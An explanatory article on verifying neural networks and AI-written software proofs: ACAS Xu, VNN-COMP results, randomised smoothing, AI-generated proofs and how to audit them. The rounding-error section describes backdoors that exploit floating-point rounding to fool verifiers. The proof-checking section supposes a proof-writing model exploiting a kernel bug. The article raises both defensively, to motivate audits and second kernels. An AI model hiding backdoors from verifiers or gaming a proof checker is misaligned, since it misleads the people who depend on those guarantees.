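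The rest of the proof translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not r" as 1 − r, and "p or q or r" as 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these values over all n clauses, which equals n exactly when every clause is satisfied. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

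This works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The original proof added nodes to enforce this, but Sälzer and Lange showed that those nodes also allowed some values in between. Their replacement has the same form as the two-input example with x₂ fixed at ½. Its output, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the problem is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three different values. These results concern the worst case. Verifying networks trained for practical tasks, which do not encode logic puzzles, can be much easier.

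### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues developed the verifier Reluplex to verify a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Earlier specialised verifiers could handle only networks with up to about 20 hidden nodes. The original ACAS Xu design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft computers. Developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

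Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and for "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It allows variables to break the ReLU rule temporarily, corrects them as it goes, and splits on a ReLU only after correcting it five times. Katz and colleagues compared it with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit. No SMT solver solved more than two, and the commercial solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

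They then checked ten properties of the system, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
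| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 hours and 3 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

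The proofs for the property in the first row took 1.5 million case splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ (a 91-digit number) conceivable combinations of ReLU states for each network. After Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the state of all the others.

Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations of the "worst score" property were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. In that case, the error was in the specification. The violation in the last row, however, was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the developers intended to retrain the network.

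Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. The proofs cover infinitely many situations, but they do not show that aircraft following the advice will not collide. Proving that would require a model of how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

### What verifiers can do now

Researchers compare their tools at the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where the ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. PyRAT, which came third overall, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries. Some of the improvement comes from graphics processors, which can work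 on many cases at once.

Thirteen tools competed in VNN-COMP in 2026. Eight teams competed the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries, grouped into 24 sets. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer.

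The winner, α,β-CROWN from the University of Illinois, settled 3,164 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, and adjusts the relaxation to tighten the bounds. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 queries settled. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

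The overall share hides large differences. Nearly a third of the queries concern tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91%. Its results on eight of the sets were:

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
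| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 0.5–68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

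Size is not the only thing that determines whether a property can be proved. The winner proved every property in the set for VGGNet-16, by far the largest of these networks, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign queries. The percentages are also a poor guide to how a new network would fare, because the people who propose the queries often filter out the ones they consider too easy.

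The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that doesn't split cases, suggest that case splitting helps more with finding proofs than with finding counterexamples. SuperSimple runs an attack, tries linear relaxation, and stops if neither works. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Some of the difference may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

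A high score does not guarantee that every proof is correct, because the rules accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. The designers of this set had removed most queries for which an attack could find a counterexample, so the scores cannot show whether the extra proofs are correct.

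The queries about generated car images resemble the camera problem in the braking system. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The only inputs are the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, so nobody has to define a car in pixels. However, the proofs cover only pictures that the first network can generate. Somebody would still have to show that those pictures represent what a camera sees on real roads.

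Developers can make proofs easier through certified training, which rewards a network for tight bounds as well as correct answers, but this makes the network less accurate. Ordinary networks can be more than 99% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained with this method classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier could also prove that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to two levels. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to eight levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

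### Language models

Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because they are transformers. Attention layers multiply together values that all depend on the input, so the problem stays nonlinear even after the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have the same difficulty. Their designers limited them to two or three layers, but the winning verifier still left more than a third of the queries unsettled.

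*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, would still predict the same next token (a word or part of a word) after slight changes to the numbers that represent its input. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are not sound proofs, because they depend on a safety multiplier. Raising this multiplier from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the false certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the checks relied on random sampling and attacks, which can miss errors.

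Even a sound proof of this property would be weak evidence of safety. Replacing one word with another usually changes the numbers by much more than 0.002, and an unchanged next token can still be part of harmful advice.

A more practical option is to verify a small filter that works alongside a language model. The text classifiers in VNN-COMP are of this type. A language model converts a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to classify the sentence, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Each property covers a box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. The proof does not apply to the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

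### Compact proofs of overall performance

Most of the proofs described so far cover a limited region of inputs, often the neighbourhood of a single image or sentence. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved how accurate small transformers are over all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, and on average they were right for 99.92% of inputs.

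There are 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so running a transformer on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each number added to the input multiplies the amount of computation. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the transformers perform the task, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They found that the attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. It then copies the numbers to the output according to their weights, so the largest number dominates.

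This explanation makes shorter proofs possible. For example, the order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can assume the worst case for order and check only inputs that contain at most three different numbers. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% on average. Proofs that use more of the explanation need only about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guarantees an accuracy of just 70%.

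The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation does not account for everything in the weights. A proof must allow for the largest error that the unexplained part could cause, although in practice that part behaves like harmless noise. In a larger model, these worst-case errors would add up across many more components, which Gross and colleagues consider a key challenge for the approach.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It presents the method as a way to judge explanations of how a model works, since an accurate and simple explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound.

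The models that people use are much larger. The largest with published sizes have around a trillion parameters, over 100 million times as many as the transformers in these experiments and about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it does not analyse their weights. It provides a statistical certificate, which combines a mathematical proof with evidence from sampling.

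Suppose f is an image classifier. An engineer builds a new classifier, g, which makes many copies of an image x, adds random noise to every colour value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee for the ideal version of g, which uses unlimited copies. If f gives a certain answer on the noisy copies with a probability of at least p, and p is more than ½, then g gives that answer for every image whose distance from x is less than

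R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. If a second image is at distance r from x, f gives the same answer on its noisy copies with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), however complicated f is. This bound stays above ½ as long as r is less than R.

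Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the engineer estimates it by sampling. If f gives the same answer for all of 10,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, R is then about 0.8. The certificate covers every image within that distance, including any that an attacker might choose. The chance that the sample was misleading is at most 0.1%.

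A distance of 0.8 allows one colour value to change by about 200 of its 256 levels. But changing all 1.8 million values in a camera image by a single level produces a distance of about 5.3, well outside the certificate. The guarantee applies to g, not f, so a car would have to run its network many times on every image. More noise increases R for a given p but makes the images harder to recognise.

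Other statistical methods offer weaker guarantees. NNV and n2v, two VNN-COMP tools, can use conformal prediction, which runs the network on random inputs and calculates a range that should contain the output for the next random input with a stated probability. For the two-input network, such a range could leave out the value at (1, 0), because random inputs almost never land near that corner. SobolBox, another competitor, reports that a property holds if an extensive search for the network's highest and lowest outputs finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", and the organisers penalised the tool for two wrong answers about the generated car images.

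## Proving the code around the model and auditing the proof

Most of the code in an AI system is ordinary software. In the braking system, one program unpacks the camera's images, another runs the network, and others take the median and operate the brakes. A chatbot needs software that queues requests, keeps users' conversations apart and controls which files the model can open. This code follows exact rules, so engineers can specify much of it without defining a concept like "pedestrian". The main obstacle to proving it correct was the amount of work, which AI has now greatly reduced.

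### The cost of a proof before AI

The usual baseline for proof effort is seL4, a verified operating-system core with 8,700 lines of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) estimates that the proof took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. According to Donaldson, the proof of CompCert, a verified compiler, is more than five times as long as the compiler itself.

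Keeping a proof up to date also took a lot of work. Donaldson reports that when the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, repairing the proofs took around a person-year. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had predicted this problem in 1979, arguing that a modified program need not be any easier to verify than the original. Many programs change every week, so a proof that takes a year to repair would nearly always apply to an old version.

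### Proofs written by AI in 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification start-up Theorem published proofs about far more code than any earlier project had attempted. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. Each test is a small program that feeds arbitrary bytes to a library and watches for a crash. A single run covers one input. Claude instead proved a statement about all inputs up to a limit:

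For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

A memory-safety error means the program reads or writes memory it should not, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a check that programmers build into their code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all. However, the property is limited, because an image-decoding library could produce the wrong picture every time and still satisfy it.

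According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, and the work took a few weeks. The proofs apply to the programs as compiled for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. They assume that each program runs as a single thread, contains all the library code it needs, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a version of Linux that matches its mathematical model. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked every proof.

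Reports of the total length differ widely. The Russian technology site OpenNET gives about 180 million lines in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), while the software researcher Alperen Keles gives a billion. OpenNET also reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. At that rate, 239 programs would need about 140 million lines, which is closer to OpenNET's total.

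OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where a library needed a fix, the proof can apply only to the corrected code, so people running an older version don't benefit from it until they update.

Google DeepMind proved much stronger properties of a single piece of software. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe proofs about libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The properties include:

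- **Handshake secrecy**: an outsider cannot learn the secret that two users agree on when they start a conversation.
- **Authentication**: a message really comes from the person it appears to come from.
- **Forward secrecy**: somebody who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security**: after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the users' devices have exchanged new keys.

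Cryptographers had long proved properties like these about protocols on paper. Chaudhuri and colleagues report the first proofs that connect them to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The proofs go down to the individual instructions for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design that most phones use. Some of the proofs assume that encryption is unbreakable, while others assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve and show that an attacker's chance of success is limited.

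An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and a team of other agents searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people have to trust. (The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million" lines.) *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code base.

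The proofs apply to a small test program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. As EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out, they do not cover the whole library. They also cannot protect a user whose phone has spyware that reads messages from the screen.

### Software that serves language models

Unlike the previous two projects, Keystone will deal with software written specifically for AI. In this ARIA-funded project, Donaldson and collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland are using AI and proof assistants to build verified software, especially the infrastructure that serves language models to users. A useful theorem would be that text from one user's conversation never reaches another user.

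Proofs of this kind cover the code around the model, not the accuracy or safety of the model's outputs. Verified software could deliver every prompt to the right model and every answer to the right user, but the answers could still be dangerous medical advice. Similarly, even with a proof that the braking system's image decoder never crashes, the network could still misjudge the distance in a correctly decoded image.

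Verified code matters more when it limits what the model can do. Suppose a language model can read files only through a program that checks permissions. If engineers prove that the program never opens a file outside one folder, the result holds whatever the model requests, for the same reason that the median rule holds whatever the camera outputs. The model could still misuse files inside the folder.

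### What an auditor has to examine

In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because a proof checker catches their mistakes. Someone still has to examine the rest of the trusted base, and a good order is to start with the theorem and work outwards to the running system.

SP1 Hypercube shows why this is necessary. SP1 runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it did so correctly, so others can rely on the result without rerunning the program. It imitates a RISC-V processor and records each step as a row of numbers, which must satisfy equations called constraints. If the constraints were too loose, a dishonest user could "prove" a false result.

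In October 2025, SP1's developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security company Nethermind had verified 62 of the processor's instructions in Lean. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) compared the announcement with the theorems and found that the proofs covered less than a reader might assume.

### Read the theorem

An auditor should start with the formal statement, because a phrase like "formally verified" can mean almost anything. A short example comes from Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. A general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean and proved the following theorem about the result:

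For all data under 1 GB and every compression level, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This guarantee is useful because it means that nobody loses data by compressing it. But the theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, not damaged files or files that an attacker wrote. And it applies to the Lean translation, so users of the C library cannot rely on it.

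SP1's theorems were narrower than the announcement in a different way. The announcement used the word "correctness", but Gunton explains that the theorems establish only soundness, meaning that every step the constraints accept is a correct RISC-V step. Soundness prevents fraud, but the theorems do not establish that the constraints accept every correct step, so SP1 might be unable to produce a proof for a program that ran correctly.

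The theorem for the addition instruction, for example, covers one step of that instruction. If a row of numbers satisfies the constraints and represents a real step, and SP1 and the official RISC-V model start in the same state, the theorem guarantees that they are in the same state after the addition. Covering a whole program would also require a proof that the steps fit together.

### List the assumptions

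Assumptions enter a Lean proof as hypotheses or axioms. Hypotheses are conditions in the theorem itself, so a reader can see them. Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof, and they may be in a different file. A single false axiom can make every statement provable, including false ones. The auditor should run the Lean command that lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, even indirectly.

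SP1's proofs used four axioms of their own, and each theorem had at least three hypotheses. Most of these were reasonable, such as the condition that a row represents a real step rather than padding. The table lists some that deserve closer attention, including two gaps that the announcement disclosed.

| Assumption | Why it was there | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| SP1's memory-protection feature is off | With the feature on, a step can run without a check that it belongs to the loaded program | The proofs do not cover runs that use the feature |
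| Every memory access passes the processor's permission check | Lean ran out of computing budget on a loop in the RISC-V model | Probably none, since the RISC-V standard implies it for a processor as simple as SP1's |
| Instructions that store more than one byte use properly aligned addresses | The developers intended to derive this from other facts later | The proofs do not cover other addresses |
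| The address calculated for one type of jump is a multiple of 4 | The developers expected to prove this for a newer version | The proof leaves out a case in which SP1 has a bug |
| SP1's parts exchange data correctly, and its memory is consistent | The project did not verify these parts | Proofs about single steps do not add up to a proof about a whole run |

The jump instruction in the fourth row, JALR, adds a fixed offset to a stored address, sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, and jumps to the result. If the sum is 1001, the program should continue at 1000. SP1 left out the step that sets the last digit to zero, so its target address was 1001, and its constraints rejected the jump because 1001 is not a multiple of 4.

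The theorem for JALR is still true. Its hypothesis requires the sum to be a multiple of 4, which rules out 1001. Even without that hypothesis, a soundness theorem would not have exposed the bug, because it covers only steps that the constraints accept, and the constraints wrongly rejected this one. Gunton considers the practical effect limited, since compilers almost never produce jumps like this. But a reader of the announcement would have expected a verified processor to handle them.

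### Check that the model matches the deployed system

The next task is to compare the mathematical model with what people actually run. Proofs about compiled code have an advantage here because they do not depend on the compiler. If engineers prove something about the source code instead, they also have to trust the compiler that turns it into machine instructions, and compilers have many bugs. With a proof about compiled code, the auditor can also confirm that the deployed file is identical, byte for byte, to the file in the proof.

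The processor and operating system must still match those the proof covers. Anthropic's proofs are about RISC-V, but Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's remark that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Most people also use glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, but Anthropic used musl, a simpler one. The proofs are therefore strong evidence about the libraries' source code, but they do not strictly apply to the compiled versions on most computers.

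In September 2026, the security companies Zellic and V12 set out to close this gap, which takes a lot of extra work. The string comparison function has 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, but 316 in the version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor. Six weeks later, Zellic published a proof about a complete run of a program that uses glibc on x86. The proof assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the program. The theorem also allows the program to crash during startup.

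Such mismatches have caused failures. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and must keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers also looked for bugs in the verified protocols but found none.

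An auditor with limited time should therefore start at the boundary between verified and unverified code. In an AI system, that boundary includes the code that turns a model's output into an action, such as the program that reads a distance from the camera network and passes it to the median rule. If this program treated centimetres as metres, the proofs about the median rule and the controller would still be valid, but the car would brake far too late.

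### Rounding errors in "verified" networks

Verifiers usually analyse a neural network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but computers round. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven significant decimal digits and cannot represent odd whole numbers above 2²⁴ (16,777,216).

If a network takes an input x between 0 and 1, adds 16,777,216, applies a ReLU and subtracts 16,777,216, its output equals x in exact arithmetic. An exact verifier will therefore prove that the output is at least 0.9 whenever x is at least 0.9. On a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers, the first sum rounds to 16,777,216, so the output is 0 for every x and the deployed network violates the property, even though the proof is valid in exact arithmetic.

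Dániel Zombori and colleagues used this weakness in 2021 to build networks that fooled a complete verifier. They showed that an attacker could add a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers the wrong answer, to any network without the verifier detecting it. They also found that tiny random changes to the weights defeat this attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

Ordinary networks can also have the problem. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for images on which trained classifiers were only just robust, according to a complete verifier. Near some of these images, they found others that the same network classified differently, so the verifier's robustness results were wrong in those cases.

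Engineers can account for rounding in the deployed network by proving a stricter limit. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.01 and the limit is 1.5, they should prove that the exact output never exceeds 1.49. They need a reliable bound on the rounding error, which depends on the hardware and the order in which it adds numbers.

### Recheck the proof with another program

Verifiers also round their own calculations and have ordinary bugs, so an auditor should not rely on a single tool. Several independent programs can do the kernel's job for Lean proofs. A presentation by Lean (2026) explains that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. This matters more now that language models write the proofs, because a model that searches long enough for any proof the kernel accepts might come across a bug in the kernel.

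Checking a proof with a second kernel cannot reveal that the theorem is the wrong one. Gunton points out that Lean first translates what a user writes into a simpler language for the kernel. A bug in the translation could lead the kernel to accept a valid proof of a different statement. Auditors can guard against this with Comparator, a tool that Keles reports is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs.

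Anthropic took similar precautions when AI agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The project compared its theorem with the statement in Lean's main mathematical library, confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and had no missing steps, and checked it with a second kernel. These checks are harder to repeat for software, because a new program rarely has an established formal statement to compare with.

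Most neural-network verifiers have no kernel and only report that a property holds. Proof certificates address this by recording why each case is impossible, in a form that a much simpler program can check.

The network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), shows how this works. To prove that y is at most 1.5, the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and looks for a violation in each case. If x₁ ≥ x₂, a violation would have to satisfy all of these conditions:

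y = x₁ − x₂, x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 0, y > 1.5

The first three together give y ≤ 1, which contradicts the fourth. The certificate lists a multiplier for each condition, chosen so that multiplying the conditions by these numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction. Here, with the inequalities all written in the same direction, every multiplier is 1 and the sum is 0 < −0.5, which is false. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The checker needs only multiplication and addition, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

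The verifier needs a list of multipliers for every case, and the checker must confirm that the cases cover all the inputs. These lists can take a lot of space. The ACAS Xu property that took 1.5 million case splits would need more than 1.5 million lists. With around a thousand conditions per list, that is over a billion numbers, although many would be zero. But producing the certificates can add little running time. In 2022, Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added them to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and found that on ACAS Xu it could almost always produce them with little slowdown.

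Developers also lose flexibility, because each shortcut that makes a verifier faster needs a justification that the checker can verify, so a tool with many optimisations is harder to adapt. A certificate for exact arithmetic removes the verifier's rounding errors, but the deployed network still needs a margin for its own.

### Attack the result with tests

After these checks, the auditor should still try to break the system. Gunton describes how the official RISC-V test suite exposed the JALR bug. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 relevant tests. It failed one because it had never implemented the instruction being tested, and the other because of the missing step in JALR. The tests take their expected answers from the same official model that the Lean proofs used, so they could detect a difference that the theorem's assumptions had excluded.

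Kiran Gopinathan put the Lean version of zlib through a much larger test, a fuzzing campaign that ran the program 105 million times and found two bugs, both outside the proved part. One was in the unverified code that reads archive files. The other was in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The second is more worrying because it could affect other verified programs too. Even so, the result counts in favour of the proof, since a campaign of that size would probably have found several memory errors in a typical C library.

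Tests can also check a specification. OpenNET reports that Anthropic used AI to write a verified interpreter for part of the programming language Python. The proof shows that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language, but that description could be wrong. Anthropic therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases.

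DeepMind put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the Signal code. In both cases, according to Schock, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification is strong enough to exclude those two bugs, though not necessarily others.

### Whether people can check a claim of proof

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, doubts that most people can make use of a claim that software is verified, and compares such claims with bug reports. A bug report gives an input and the wrong result, so any programmer can check the report by running the input. A claim of proof covers all inputs, and a mistake in any definition, machine model or proof tool can undermine it. A reader has to understand all of these to check the claim.

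Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to use Lean to model the company's software for building AI agents and to look for errors. This led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real, which programmers could confirm in the code itself. They add that such a run does not show that the rest of the code is correct, because the proofs are about a model and a specification that the AI wrote.

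Keles also argues that AI has removed an informal safeguard. When a proof took years, its authors staked their reputations on it, reviewers examined it closely, and other researchers built on it. Verified systems still had bugs. By Keles's rough guess, AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and expert reviewers cannot keep up. Keles wants people to stop calling software "verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and the parts they trust.

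Auditing is practical partly because the trusted parts are much smaller than the proofs. At 200 lines an hour, an expert could read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs in 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks. Reading all 6.5 million lines of proof at that speed would take more than 15 years. Spending three weeks on an audit is realistic for an app that many people depend on, but not for every small program.

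Leip adds that experts need to check much of the trusted base only once. Every later project can reuse a checked proof kernel and processor model, so only the statements about the new program need a fresh review. Keles replies in effect that the models of the processor and of Linux are still very large. A single mistake in a shared model can also invalidate many proofs, but more people have a reason to look for mistakes in it, and they can test it by running the same instructions on real processors.

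A proof is harder to check than a bug report, but developers can make part of the claim just as concrete by publishing the theorem in plain words next to its formal version, the list of axioms, the exact file that the proof covers, and a set of broken versions that the verifier rejects. A programmer who knows nothing about logic can then run the verifier on the broken versions and compare the published file with the one on a real machine. Anthropic has done part of this by publishing its trusted components, the specifications that Claude could not prove, and proofs for the programs that needed no changes.

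## Testing what the proofs leave out

A proof about the braking system rests on assumptions about the grip of the road, the accuracy of the sensors and the behaviour of the installed chip. Engineers can check these assumptions only by observation, and they can observe only a sample of cases. How strongly a sample supports an assumption depends on its size and on how the testers collected it.

### The rule of three

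Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can ask how large p would have to be to make such a run unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

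Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system passes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

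If a car makes 3,000 emergency stops on a test track without a failure, the result supports the claim that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. With one failure, the same claim would require about 4,700 stops.

The rule also applies to hours of operation. To support a rate below one failure in a billion hours, a system must run for about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without failing. Regulators use the one-in-a-billion rate for aircraft, and *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains where it comes from. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, and none should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each can occur only about once in a billion hours.

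### Why testing alone cannot show such rates

In 1993, two papers argued that testing, however ingenious, could not be sufficient for these requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

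Running the tests faster than real time helps only with systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. A flight controller that already handles ten inputs a second gains nothing. The brake controller is more like the flight controller. Emergencies are rare, but it also decides many times a second not to brake, and any of those decisions could be wrong.

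Another idea was to extrapolate from the bugs developers had already fixed. Butler and Finelli took a program that had failed on 98% of inputs at first and on under 0.1% after its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

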